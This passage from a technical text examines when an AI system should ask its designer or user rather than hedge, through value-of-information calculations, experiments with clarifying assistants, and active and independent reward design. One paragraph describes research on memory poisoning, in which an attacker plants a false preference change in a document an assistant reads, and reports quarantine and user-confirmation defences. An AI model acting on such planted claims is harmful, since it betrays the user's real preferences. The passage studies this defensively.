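The final premise is that the agent maximises expected reward. An agent that hedges violates this deliberately, and one with limited computation may fail to find the best action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider an assistant that proposes $K$ possible actions after each answer and takes the best of them. Suppose rewards lie in a range of width $D$, and each proposal comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. The assistant then falls short of the best possible reward by at most $\varepsilon + (D-\varepsilon)\delta^K$ on average. With $D=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$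 and $\delta=0.2$, this bound is 0.24 for one proposal and about 0.05 for five. An answer that offers a potential improvement of 0.1 is therefore sure to help an assistant that makes five proposals, but not necessarily one that makes a single proposal.

### When the designer may be wrong

Good's argument doesn't require a perfectly reliable designer. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the argument to agents that update on uncertain information. But the designer's errors make an answer worth less.

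Suppose the designer gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the truth. A robot that follows her answer loses 4 if she wrongly warns it off harmless terrain, and 26 if she wrongly sends it across harmful terrain. Its expected reward is

$$9.8 - e\,(0.95 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 26) = 9.8 - 5.1e$$

With an error rate of 10%, this comes to 9.29, and the answer is worth 0.79 to the mean planner instead of 1.3. Once the error rate reaches about 25.5%, the mean planner gains nothing from the answer.

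At that error rate, a warning raises the robot's probability of harm from 5% to only about 13%, where crossing and the detour are equally good, so the robot no longer has a reason to change its plan. If the designer is even less reliable, a robot that updates correctly will cross despite the warning, and the answer neither helps nor hurts it. But a robot that obeys every warning does worse than if it had never asked. With an error rate of 40%, it expects 7.76 instead of 8.5.

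The two kinds of mistake also lower the reward by different amounts. If $f$ is the rate of false alarms and $m$ the rate of missed dangers, the expected reward is $9.8 - 3.8f - 1.3m$. A single missed danger loses far more reward than a single false alarm, but the terrain is usually harmless, so there are many more opportunities for false alarms. If the designer is nervous and always says "harmful", an obedient robot gets 6, the value of the detour. If she always says "harmless", it gets 8.5, the same as if it had never asked.

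### A cautious robot has more to gain

The value of an answer depends on what the robot would have done without it. A worst-case planner would have taken the detour, so a perfect answer raises its expected reward from 6 to 9.8, a gain of 3.8. The mean planner gains 1.3. The difference of 2.5 is the expected reward that the worst-case planner loses by playing safe when it has no answer.

This holds more generally. Once a robot knows the true reward, it has no reason to hedge and can choose the same plan as the mean planner. Without the answer, no robot can expect more reward than the mean planner, which maximises expected reward. A perfect answer is therefore worth at least as much to a robot that hedges as to the mean planner, and the more expected reward the robot's caution gives up, the more the answer is worth to it.

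The figure of 3.8 depends on the 5% probability of harm, which the robot has little reason to trust. But changing that probability has little effect on the gain over the detour.

| Probability of harm | Expected reward with a perfect answer | Gain for the mean planner | Gain over the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.96 | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| 5% | 9.80 | 1.30 | 3.80 |
| 13.3% | 9.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 8.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |

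As the probability of harm rises from 1% to 13.3%, the answer becomes more than thirteen times as valuable to the mean planner, but only about an eighth less valuable to a robot that would otherwise take the detour. A designer who doesn't trust the prior can therefore be fairly sure that her answer is worth between 3 and 4 to the robot that would take the detour, as long as harm is unlikely, but she can't say much about what it is worth to the mean planner.

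The robot can also reuse the answer. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 19. Asking would not be worthwhile for a single crossing, but a robot that would otherwise take the detour makes up the loss after 5 encounters. The mean planner, which gains 1.3 from the answer each time, needs 15. If the designer answers wrongly 10% of the time, these numbers rise to 6 and 25. A wrong answer then misleads the robot at every encounter until someone notices.

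### Judging the question by its worst outcome

These calculations assume that the robot plans for the worst case but values questions by their average benefit. If it applies the worst-case rule to questions too, even a perfect answer is worth nothing to it. In the worst case, it learns that the terrain is harmful, takes the detour and earns 6, which is what it would earn without asking. If asking reduces its reward at all, the robot will never ask and will always take the detour.

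A worst-case planner values an answer when it has no safe plan to fall back on. Suppose the detour is closed and there are two crossings, one worth 10 and the other −20, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Its lowest reward is −20 if it guesses and 10 if it asks, so it would give up as much as 30 in reward for the answer. It refuses to ask only when its cautious plan is already the best response to the worst case, which is often true when the robot has a good hedge.

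Minimax regret avoids the problem. The detour has a regret of 4 if the terrain is harmless. After a perfect answer, the robot always chooses the best plan, so its only regret is the reward it gave up to ask. It will therefore give up as much as 4 for the answer. If it can choose its plan at random, its largest expected regret without asking is only 3.47, so it will give up no more than that. This equals the mean planner's largest gain in the table, because randomised minimax regret is determined by the prior under which ignorance loses the most reward.

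According to Ahmed and Salow, Good raised a related worry in 1974, that his theorem may fail for agents with imprecise probabilities, and he credited Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld with the point. Such an agent assigns harm a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which is close to what a designer has in mind when she distrusts the 5%.

Fallible answers also cause problems for cautious rules. If the designer may be wrong, her answer of "harmless" doesn't rule out harm, so a robot that guards against every remaining candidate still takes the detour. A worst-case planner that works from samples will act inconsistently. With an error rate of 10%, the answer "harmless" lowers the probability of harm to about 0.6%, but 100 samples from the posterior will still include a harmful candidate about 44% of the time. The robot then takes the detour even though it asked and the answer favored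 crossing.

### When asking beats hedging

For a robot that would otherwise take the detour, and that values questions by their average benefit, the conditions for asking fit into one inequality. Let $n$ be the number of encounters for which the robot can use the answer, $a$ the probability that the designer replies, and $c$ the cost of the question, which the robot pays whether or not she replies. Asking is better on average if

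$$a\,n\,(3.8 - 5.1e) > c$$

The gain of 3.8 from asking depends on the stakes. If the detour were worth 9.9 instead of 6, the gain would shrink to about 0.1, and the robot might as well take the detour without asking. The answer must also be able to change what the robot does. If the robot would take the detour even after hearing that the terrain is harmless, perhaps because the crossing is closed for repairs, the gain is zero, however uncertain the robot was.

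The terms other than reliability can partly compensate for one another. A question that takes a lot of effort to ask can be worthwhile if the answer applies to hundreds of encounters, and a designer who is often away can still be worth asking if the question takes little effort. But above an error rate of about 75%, the bracket becomes negative, and no amount of reuse helps a robot that obeys the answer. A robot that knew the designer was wrong that often could do the opposite of what she said, so the greater danger is a robot that overestimates her reliability.

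When nobody is there to answer, $a$ is zero and the robot should hedge. Asking is easiest for slow, repeated decisions, where the robot can pause to ask and use the answer again.

### Tests with assistants and robots

In 2026, several research groups built the comparison between asking and acting into language-model systems. The unknown in these systems is usually what a user meant by a request, so the user takes the designer's role.

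In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and estimates how each answer would change its probabilities. The assistant subtracts a fixed penalty for asking from each question's value of information and asks the question with the highest result. When no result is positive, it stops asking and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

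They tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of twenty questions, the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to choose among 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third task, it recommended a flight based on the user's earlier choices, and in the fourth, it bought a product after they had removed details from the request. They compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide for itself, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

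Two dialogues from Dong and colleagues show how the stakes change the number of questions their assistant asks. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions because another was no longer worth the 0.05 penalty for asking, and it guessed correctly with only 55% confidence. A rule that waited for 90% confidence needed 17 questions to reach the same animal. In the medical case, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but the diagnosis was wrong. The assistant estimated that another question was still worth 0.70, so it continued to the thirteenth and corrected the diagnosis. Dong and colleagues chose these dialogues as illustrations, so they are little evidence that the assistant usually does this well.

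Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they tuned the alternatives separately. With Gemini on the combined animal and medical games, the rule's lead disappeared as the penalty for each question rose.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
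| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

The rule asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so with accurate estimates it should never do worse on average than never asking. Unless the loss in the last row was due to chance, the premise of a correct model failed there, and the model's estimates of what the answers were worth were too high. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the reward was ten times higher.

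Small margins in these results deserve caution. Another table in the paper gives 7.38 for the rule and 5.96 for the best alternative in what appears to be the same setting as the first row. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, asking a fixed 20 questions in the animal game and 10 in the medical one scored 14.40, slightly higher than the rule's 14.14. In the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, asking nothing was best.

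Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compare the value of asking with the value of acting, but they let the user correct the assistant afterwards. Their system, REVOIR, proposes several possible intentions and several questions, and simulates how a user with each intention would reply. It asks only if the expected reward after the best question, minus the user's effort in reading and answering it, is higher than the expected reward of acting now.

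One of their experiments directly compares the value of information with information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, they ran REVOIR and a variant that used the same beliefs and costs but chose questions to reduce entropy. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest question allowance, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness. The variant asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The difference in correctness is small, but the variant's three or four extra questions brought no improvement, as one would expect if some were like the question about gravel.

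When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on those corrections and scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections. The entropy-reducing variant needed 6.9 to reach 0.58. Acting first is reasonable when the user can fix a mistake with one more message, but it is a bad strategy at the edge of a lava field, where the correction would come too late.

In a simulated household, REVOIR had to cook meals that respected a user's unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56.0% for new ones. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than a system that always asked. This lead probably came from the examples and from making better use of the answers, rather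 than from asking less. Without the examples, REVOIR only roughly matched the system that always asked, though it used a small fraction of the questions. The result is therefore probably consistent with Good's argument that more answers should not hurt when questions are free, as they nearly were in this experiment.

The users in these experiments were language models. For the factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated users against human annotators, who agreed with 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. They call testing with real users an important next step. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose only benefit is to make a later one useful.

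*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) applies a similar rule to a physical robot that follows spoken instructions and pointing gestures. In one trial, the robot assigned probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41 to two bottles, which became about 0.57 and 0.43 after it discarded unlikely alternatives and rescaled. A yes-or-no question that tells the bottles apart is then worth 43% of the reward for success, so the robot asks when the penalty for asking is smaller than that. Clarification raised the number of successful plans from 20 to 22 out of 24 (83.3% to 91.7%), but eight tasks with three attempts each are too few to show how much the questions helped. The robot also assumes that the person always answers correctly, and it allows only one question.

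### The missing comparison with a hedge

None of these experiments compares asking with hedging. When they don't ask, all three systems act on a best guess, either the action with the highest expected reward or the most probable target. A travel assistant could also hedge by buying a refundable ticket that is acceptable under every likely preference, but the experiments include no such option.

This affects when a system should ask. In the detour example, an answer is worth 1.3 to a system that guesses, so if asking reduced the reward by 2, the system would cross without asking. But a designer who refuses to let the robot gamble on a 5% prior has ruled that out, so she must choose between the detour and a question. Compared with the detour, an answer is worth 3.8 to her, which is more than the 2 lost by asking.

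Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, come closer to a choice among all three. They study an assistant that remembers a user's preferences and then reads that one of them has changed. The user may really have changed her mind, or an attacker may have planted the claim in a document. Let $\zeta$ be the probability of an attack. Accepting the claim is a mistake with probability $\zeta$, and rejecting it is a mistake with probability $1-\zeta$. The assistant can also ask the user, at a cost $\kappa$ measured in units of one mistake, and receives a wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. If it always follows the answer, it should ask when

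$$\min(\zeta,\, 1-\zeta) > \kappa + \varepsilon$$

If asking carries a penalty of 0.05 and 10% of answers are wrong, the robot should ask whenever the probability of an attack is between 15% and 85%.

The proof compares the expected losses from accepting, rejecting and asking. By the same comparison, the mean planner in the detour example should ask when $1.3 > c + 5.1e$. This condition looks different from the theorem's because both mistakes are equally bad in the theorem, whereas in the example crossing harmful terrain loses 26 and an unnecessary detour loses 4.

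As a further limit, Hossain and colleagues note that an assistant may have reason to ask in more cases if it combines the answer with what it already knows instead of just following it. They also admit a circularity, since they define a genuine change partly by what the user would confirm and then assume that asking her reveals it with a known error rate. The theorem therefore gives no evidence about how reliable real answers are.

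Their working assistant instead chooses among six actions and asks the user when the entropy of that choice is high. The threshold is set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. Without questions, the share of genuine changes that it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points. The assistant can also quarantine a claim, storing it where it can't influence any response until other evidence supports it. If no such evidence appears within about 14 days, the assistant deletes the claim.

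Quarantine is a form of hedging, and it has the usual drawback: the assistant adapted to genuine changes more slowly than a memory that always accepts the latest claim. However, fixed attacks succeeded against the assistant only 11.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% for that memory. The assistant asks instead of quarantining a claim because its choice of action is uncertain. It doesn't estimate how much reward the answer would add or how much would be lost by waiting in quarantine.

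## Asking the designer to choose between reward functions

The assistants in those experiments asked people about their goals in ordinary language. When the designer is writing a reward function, the robot can instead ask her to choose between several. In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, the robot shows Alice a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The robot then updates its posterior, chooses a new set and asks again.

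### What two poor options reveal

Their flight-shopping story shows why this helps. Alice remembers to penalize stops but forgets about overnight flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The flights below fit the prices and choices in the story.

| Flight | Layover | Overnight | Price plus what Alice would pay to avoid its drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | $14 |
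| $7 | No | Yes | $10 |
| $8 | Yes | No | $13 |

The $7 flight is the best for her even though it is overnight. Her final proxy, which is the price plus 5 for a layover, ranks that flight first, so she has no reason to change it.

Suppose the robot already knows the designer's layover penalty and is inferring her penalty $p$ for overnight flights. With penalties included, the $7 flight totals $7 + p$ and the $8 flight totals 13, so the $7 flight is best whenever $p$ is below 6. The proxy reveals only which flight is best in training, so a designer who didn't mind overnight flights at all would have been just as satisfied with it.

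The robot now offers Alice two reward functions that she would never write herself, because both ignore layovers. One counts only the price, so the robot would choose the $6 flight. The other adds a heavy penalty for overnight flights, so the robot would choose the $8 flight. Both flights have a layover, so the layover penalty cancels and Alice compares $6 + p$ with 8. If she answers correctly, she chooses the second reward function, and the robot learns that $p$ is above 2.

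The question is informative because the $7 flight is no longer an option. If it were, Alice would choose it, and the robot would learn nothing about how she ranks the other two.

If Alice never makes a mistake, the robot can't learn any more about $p$ from these three flights. It knows that $p$ is between 2 and 6, and the one remaining comparison, between the $6 and $7 flights, doesn't help because both fly overnight. To find out whether $p$ is 3 or 5, it would need different flights.

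### Choosing the most informative question

The robot interprets each answer with the 2017 likelihood, except that Alice's options are now only the reward functions in the query. If the query is the set $\tilde{R}_t$ and the true reward is $r^*$, the probability that she picks the proxy $w$ is

$$P(w \mid r^*, \tilde{R}_t) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(w)]\big)}{\sum_{w' \in \tilde{R}_t} \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(w')]\big)}$$

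The sum in the denominator runs over a few options instead of every proxy Alice could have written, which removes much of the computation that made the original method slow. The formula also allows for mistakes. The $8 flight is better than the $6 flight by only 1, so with $\beta = 1$ she picks the right reward function 73% of the time. Her answer makes a penalty above 2 more likely but doesn't prove it.

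To choose a query, the robot maximises the mutual information between Alice's answer and the true reward, given the earlier queries and answers $D_t$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(\tilde{R}_t) = H[w \mid \tilde{R}_t, D_t] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r^* \sim P(r^* \mid D_t)}\, H[w \mid \tilde{R}_t, r^*]$$

$H$ is entropy. The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about what Alice will answer. If it can already predict her answer, there is little point in asking. The second term measures how uncertain it would still be about her answer if it knew the true reward. This remaining uncertainty comes from Alice's own errors.

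Without the second term, the robot would favor questions that Alice can only answer at random. Suppose it offers two reward functions that pick the same flight. It can't predict her choice, so the first term is one bit. But it couldn't predict her choice even if it knew exactly what she wanted, so the second term is also one bit. The terms cancel, and the robot would learn nothing from her answer.

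Now suppose the robot considers overnight penalties of 0 and 4 equally likely and offers Alice the choice between the $6 and $8 flights. The first term is again one bit. Under either penalty, one flight is better by 2, so with $\beta = 1$ Alice picks it 88% of the time. The second term is then about 0.53 bits, so the robot expects to gain 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, so this equals the information gain. The formula is easier to compute because it uses entropies over a few possible answers rather than over a million possible rewards. The robot may still ask useless questions like the one about gravel and sand, but that matters less here because it is preparing for many test environments it hasn't seen.

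### Picking from a list or setting a few weights

The simplest query is a list of reward functions, which Mindermann and colleagues call a discrete query. Suppose there are ten possible proxies and Alice never makes a mistake. If she picks the best of all ten, her answer gives the robot at most 3.3 bits of information, and she would give the same answer if asked again. If the robot offers her two at a time, it can eventually learn her entire ranking. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings, so this could give the robot up to 21.8 bits, but it would take at least 22 questions.

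Checking every list to find the best one is impractical, because a pool of 100 proxies yields about 75 million possible lists of five. Mindermann and colleagues therefore build each list greedily. They start with a random proxy, try adding each of the others, keep the one that raises the information gain the most, and repeat until the list is full. This takes roughly 500 evaluations.

Many reward functions produce the same behaviour, so a small pool can still cover most of the possible behaviours. The true reward doesn't have to be in the pool, since the robot keeps a separate set of candidates for it. The robot works out in advance how it would behave under each proxy in the pool, so it doesn't need to plan while Alice waits.

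However, Alice may find it hard to tell which of two reward functions is worse if they lead to behaviour that is bad in very different ways. The robot can instead ask a feature query, in which she sets the weights of a few features and the robot fixes the rest. Mindermann and colleagues imagine an interface with sliders that show her how each weight changes the robot's behaviour.

In the flight example, the robot could fix the price weight at −1 and the layover weight at 0, and let Alice set the overnight penalty with a slider. Below 2, the program picks the $6 flight, and above 2 it picks the $8 flight. Alice would move the slider above 2, but it doesn't matter whether she stops at 3 or 8. The robot learns only from which flight the program picks at her setting, so it doesn't treat the number as the amount she would pay.

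The fixed weights determine what the robot can learn. If the robot fixed the layover penalty at 5 instead, the program would pick the $7 flight until the slider reached 6. Alice would leave the slider below 6, and the robot would learn nothing it didn't already know from her proxy. Mindermann and colleagues therefore optimise the fixed weights too. They begin with a small random search and improve the result by gradient descent, using a planner that computes how a small change in the weights would alter the behaviour. Even with their most computationally demanding settings, this took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

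### Tests with a simulated designer

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of query in two settings. In the first, the robot chose one of 100 flights, each described by 20 randomly generated features. In the second, called Chilly World, it moved for 20 steps around a 10 by 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects. Some objects were hot and some were cold, and the robot had to work out which to approach or avoid.

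Each experiment used one training environment and 20 queries. After every query, the robot planned with the posterior mean in 100 test environments, and Mindermann and colleagues measured its regret. They also recorded the entropy of the posterior. In most experiments, the robot considered a million possible true rewards, all equally likely at the start.

They first varied the number of options in randomly chosen lists and compared the results with full inverse reward design, in which Alice chooses from all 10,000 proxies. Longer lists gave lower regret after the first question. But after as few as five questions, a robot that used short lists did better than full inverse reward design, even though they repeated the full version 20 times. By then, the robot had mostly learned what was best in training, and further progress depended on comparisons between worse options.

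With five options per list, greedy selection substantially outperformed both random lists and full inverse reward design, and it matched a much slower search over 10,000 random lists. Its advantage over random lists grew as the robot asked more questions, probably because a random question rarely addresses the little uncertainty that remains. Feature queries worked best when the robot chose both the free feature and the fixed weights, but choosing only the free feature also gave good results.

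In another experiment, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for the way features combine. For example, Alice might mind a layover much more when it falls in the middle of the night. The robot still asked only about linear reward functions, and it recovered the quadratic reward. This is possible because Alice judges the behaviour that a linear reward produces, and her judgment reflects everything she cares about.

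The robot needed to include quadratic reward functions among its hypotheses. When it assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident in a wrong answer, with low entropy in its posterior but high regret in the test environments. A designer who looked only at the entropy would have concluded that the questions were working.

### What the results say about caution

These results show that, when the robot plans with the posterior mean, a posterior based on well-chosen questions is better than one based on repeated proxies. They don't show whether asking is better than playing safe, because Mindermann and colleagues planned with the mean even when they tested full inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had paired that method with risk-averse planning to make it safe, and the comparison leaves this out.

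Their measure, average regret, would also have made caution look bad. They drew the true reward from the robot's own prior, and the simulated Alice made mistakes at the rate the robot assumed. Under these conditions, the posterior is as reliable as the evidence allows, and planning with its mean minimizes average regret. A cautious robot could have done better only in the worst cases, which an average hides, or if its prior had been wrong.

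Active inverse reward design cannot learn about anything missing from the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using lava as their example. If the training environment contains no lava, the robot takes the same path through the dirt and grass under two reward functions that differ only in their weight on lava. Alice then has no basis for choosing between them, the two terms of the mutual information are equal, and the robot gains nothing by asking.

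Feature queries don't solve the problem. If the interface had a slider for lava, moving it would not change the robot's behaviour in training. Alice could set it to −10 because she knows lava is dangerous, but the robot would learn nothing about lava from this, because it learns only from the behaviour her setting produces.

In the earlier lava example, questions about dirt and grass could at best rule out the candidate that treats grass like dirt. That would move the mean lava weight only from about −2.9 to −3, so a robot that plans with the mean would still drive into the lava. A worst-case planner would take the detour without asking any questions.

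The experiments could not reveal this problem, because every feature in the test environments was also present in training. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments that include the missing features. Liampas asks the questions in batches of new environments and adds a cautious planner.

### Would real designers answer well?

In simulations, longer lists led to lower total regret over the 20 questions, but the simulated Alice answered just as well when she had more options, an assumption Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They expected people to be more accurate with short lists and wanted to run user studies to test this. No test of their method with real designers appears to have been published.

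The closest evidence comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), in which 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. The task was the grid world with hunger and thirst that Booth and colleagues used. Participants saw how a domain expert ranked 12 trajectories and had to pick the reward function that fitted the expert's preferences. A choice was correct if that reward function trained the better agent. When participants had only the reward functions and the ranking, they were correct 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the ranking, they were correct 93% of the time.

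A robot that learns from the answers would gain much more from the more reliable ones. If both options are equally likely to be the better one, an answer that is right 65% of the time provides about 0.07 bits, while one that is right 93% of the time provides about 0.63 bits. The robot would need roughly nine of the less reliable answers to learn as much as it would from one of the more reliable ones. But these practitioners were judging on someone else's behalf, and they couldn't watch what each reward function would make the agent do. Alice can watch, so the low figure is mostly a reason not to show her the weights alone.

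The nearest comparison for feature queries is *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which another 11 practitioners set all eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Those who received the agreement score changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Agents trained on their reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. These figures are rough, since each group had only five or six people, but they suggest that setting many weights at once is hard even for experts. A feature query with one to three free weights should be easier, though nobody seems to have tested this.

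People may do better when they judge behaviour. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had a language model write six reward functions, trained a simulated robot on each, and asked volunteers to pick the best and worst from videos of the robot's behaviour. The model then used their choices to write six new reward functions. This is close to a discrete query, although the method doesn't keep a posterior over reward functions or choose questions for information gain.

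Five volunteers worked on tasks that Yu and colleagues had also run with simulated choices. The final scores were similar or slightly lower with real people. A four-legged robot scored 11.1 instead of 12.0, and a robot hand scored 10.7 instead of 13.2. Simulated designers may therefore make such methods look somewhat better than they are, but the evidence is thin because the results varied a lot between runs. The volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while the new robots trained. Mindermann and colleagues avoid this delay by planning in advance, which is much easier in a small grid world.

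Mindermann and colleagues gave several reasons to ask Alice about reward functions instead of asking her to compare trajectories, even though people may be better at judging behaviour. There are usually far fewer reward functions than trajectories to search through, and a slider lets Alice consider hundreds of reward functions at once. Even if she judges only the behaviour, each trajectory she sees is the best one for some reward function, so it should make more sense to her than a random path. They had not tested these advantages with people.

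Researchers have tested trajectory comparisons with people more often. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) includes a study of questions chosen for information gain, with 15 participants in simulation and 12 with a physical robot. *CRED* (2026), which also designs the environments for its comparisons, includes a study with 25 participants.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, look at what people pay attention to when they answer. Their robot learns from demonstrations and works out which features the person neglected, such as how close a mug of coffee comes to someone nearby. It then chooses pairs of trajectories that differ in those features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulation, targeting the questions this way improved on standard trajectory comparisons by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, targeting the questions and telling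 people what to focus on each made the learned reward more accurate, and doing both worked best.

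## Asking for a separate reward in each environment

Every question in active inverse reward design is about the same training environment, so the answers can't reveal a weight that this environment never tests. Skalse and colleagues point out that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment, and suggest combining data from several. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that a second environment helps if its paths differ from one another in ways that no paths in the first do. In that case, even unlimited, error-free feedback from the first environment fits at least one wrong reward that feedback from both would rule out.

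A designer with several environments usually looks for one reward that works in all of them, which Ratner and colleagues call joint reward design. They propose independent reward design, or divide-and-conquer, instead. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot infers the true reward from all of them.

Joint design can be frustrating because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. A household robot arm, for example, has to avoid the furniture, give fragile objects more room and keep a comfortable distance from people, especially their heads. Balancing these aims is easier for one arrangement of vase, table and person than for every arrangement at once. Ratner (2018) presented the idea in *Cost Function Design for Planning in Robotic Systems* at a NASA workshop on autonomous missions, whose environments might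 vary in terrain and weather.

### Two rewards that disagree and both work

Suppose Alice has two training environments. In the lawn environment, the robot can reach the target by crossing five cells of dirt or three of grass. In the lava environment, it can cross eight cells of dirt or two of lava. She wants the robot to stay on the dirt in both, and writes a separate reward for each.

| Reward | Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Route in the lawn environment | Route in the lava environment |
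|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn proxy | −1, −2, 0 | Dirt | Lava |
| Lava proxy | −1, 0, −5 | Grass | Dirt |
| Average of the two | −1, −1, −2.5 | Grass | Lava |

Each proxy works in the environment Alice wrote it for and fails in the other. Their average fails in both, because it halves each penalty by averaging it with a zero that Alice never meant as a judgment. Adding the two rewards would double every weight in the average and produce the same routes. Adding rewards is nevertheless a common way to combine them, according to *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021).

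Ratner and colleagues instead treat each proxy as evidence about the true reward. If Alice writes proxies $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ for environments $\tilde M_1, \dots, \tilde M_N$, the posterior is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Each factor is the 2017 likelihood, which depends on a proxy only through the behaviour that the proxy produces in the environment it was designed for. The lava environment contains no grass, so the robot ignores the zero that Alice gave to grass in that environment's proxy.

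To see how the evidence combines, suppose the robot knows that dirt has a weight of −1 but considers two possible weights for grass and two for lava. In each environment, Alice chooses between two proxies, one for each route, and $\beta = 1$.

| Candidate weights (grass, lava) | Prior | After the lawn proxy alone | After the lava proxy alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −10 | 25% | 45% | 50% | 89% |
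| −3, 0 | 25% | 45% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| −1, −10 | 25% | 5% | 50% | 11% |
| −1, 0 | 25% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The lawn proxy is evidence only about the grass weight, so it leaves the two lava weights equally likely until the robot also sees the lava proxy, which is evidence only about lava. Given both proxies, the posterior mean weight is about −2.8 for grass and −10 for lava, so a robot that plans with the mean stays on the dirt in both environments.

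In realistic problems, the robot can't list every proxy Alice might have written, so Ratner and colleagues estimate each factor's normalising constant from a random sample of proxies. This requires planning a path for each sampled proxy. They then use the Metropolis algorithm, a standard random-sampling method, to draw candidate rewards from the posterior.

### When the answers are not independent

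Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward. In other words, it assumes that Alice bases each proxy only on what she wants and the environment it is for, not on her other proxies.

People who write several rewards in a row may not work like this. Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass, so its true weight is −1, but she mistakenly writes a reward that sends the robot over the dirt. She then copies that reward into four more environments with the same layout. If the robot initially considers grass weights of −1 and −3 equally likely, the first proxy lowers the probability of the correct weight to 11%. If the robot counts the copies as four more decisions, the probability falls to about 0.003%, even though Alice made only one decision.

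The product can also make the robot overconfident when the proxies conflict. Suppose Alice writes two rewards for the same lawn layout, one of which sends the robot over the dirt and the other over the grass. With $\beta = 1$, the robot becomes 86% confident that the grass weight is −1 rather than −3. Alice's mistake would have lost 2 in reward if the weight were −1 and 4 if it were −3, and the larger mistake is less likely under the model. With $\beta = 5$, the robot's confidence is above 99.99%. This inference is correct if the model of the designer is correct, but the rewards may conflict for a reason that the model leaves out, such as one of the lawns having been freshly seeded.

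Krasheninnikov and colleagues study conflicts of this kind between two rewards. When the model behind at least one of them is wrong, every candidate true reward may make one of the two very unlikely, and the normalised posterior is likely to be meaningless. They argue that the robot should instead use a broader distribution over rewards. Their method simulates mixtures of the behaviours that the two rewards produce, and infers a reward from each mixture. If the robot follows any reward in the resulting distribution, it earns on average at least as much true reward as if it had followed the worse of the two originals. The broader distribution gives the robot less guidance about what to do, a trade-off they found in every method they compared.

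### Tests with people

Ratner and colleagues compared independent and joint design in two user studies, in which each participant used both methods. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first study, 30 people used sliders to set the reward weights for a grid world with five types of terrain, working with five training environments. With independent design, they worked on one environment at a time, while with joint design they saw all five together and had to find one set of slider settings for all of them. Ratner and colleagues hid the true reward but showed participants the best path under it and asked them to reproduce that path. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments.

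In the second study, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The weights controlled how the arm traded off its distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Again, participants tried to reproduce a path that Ratner and colleagues had generated from a hidden reward.

Across both studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average, led to 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. In the grid world, the average ease-of-use rating more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the improvement was probably smaller with the arm.

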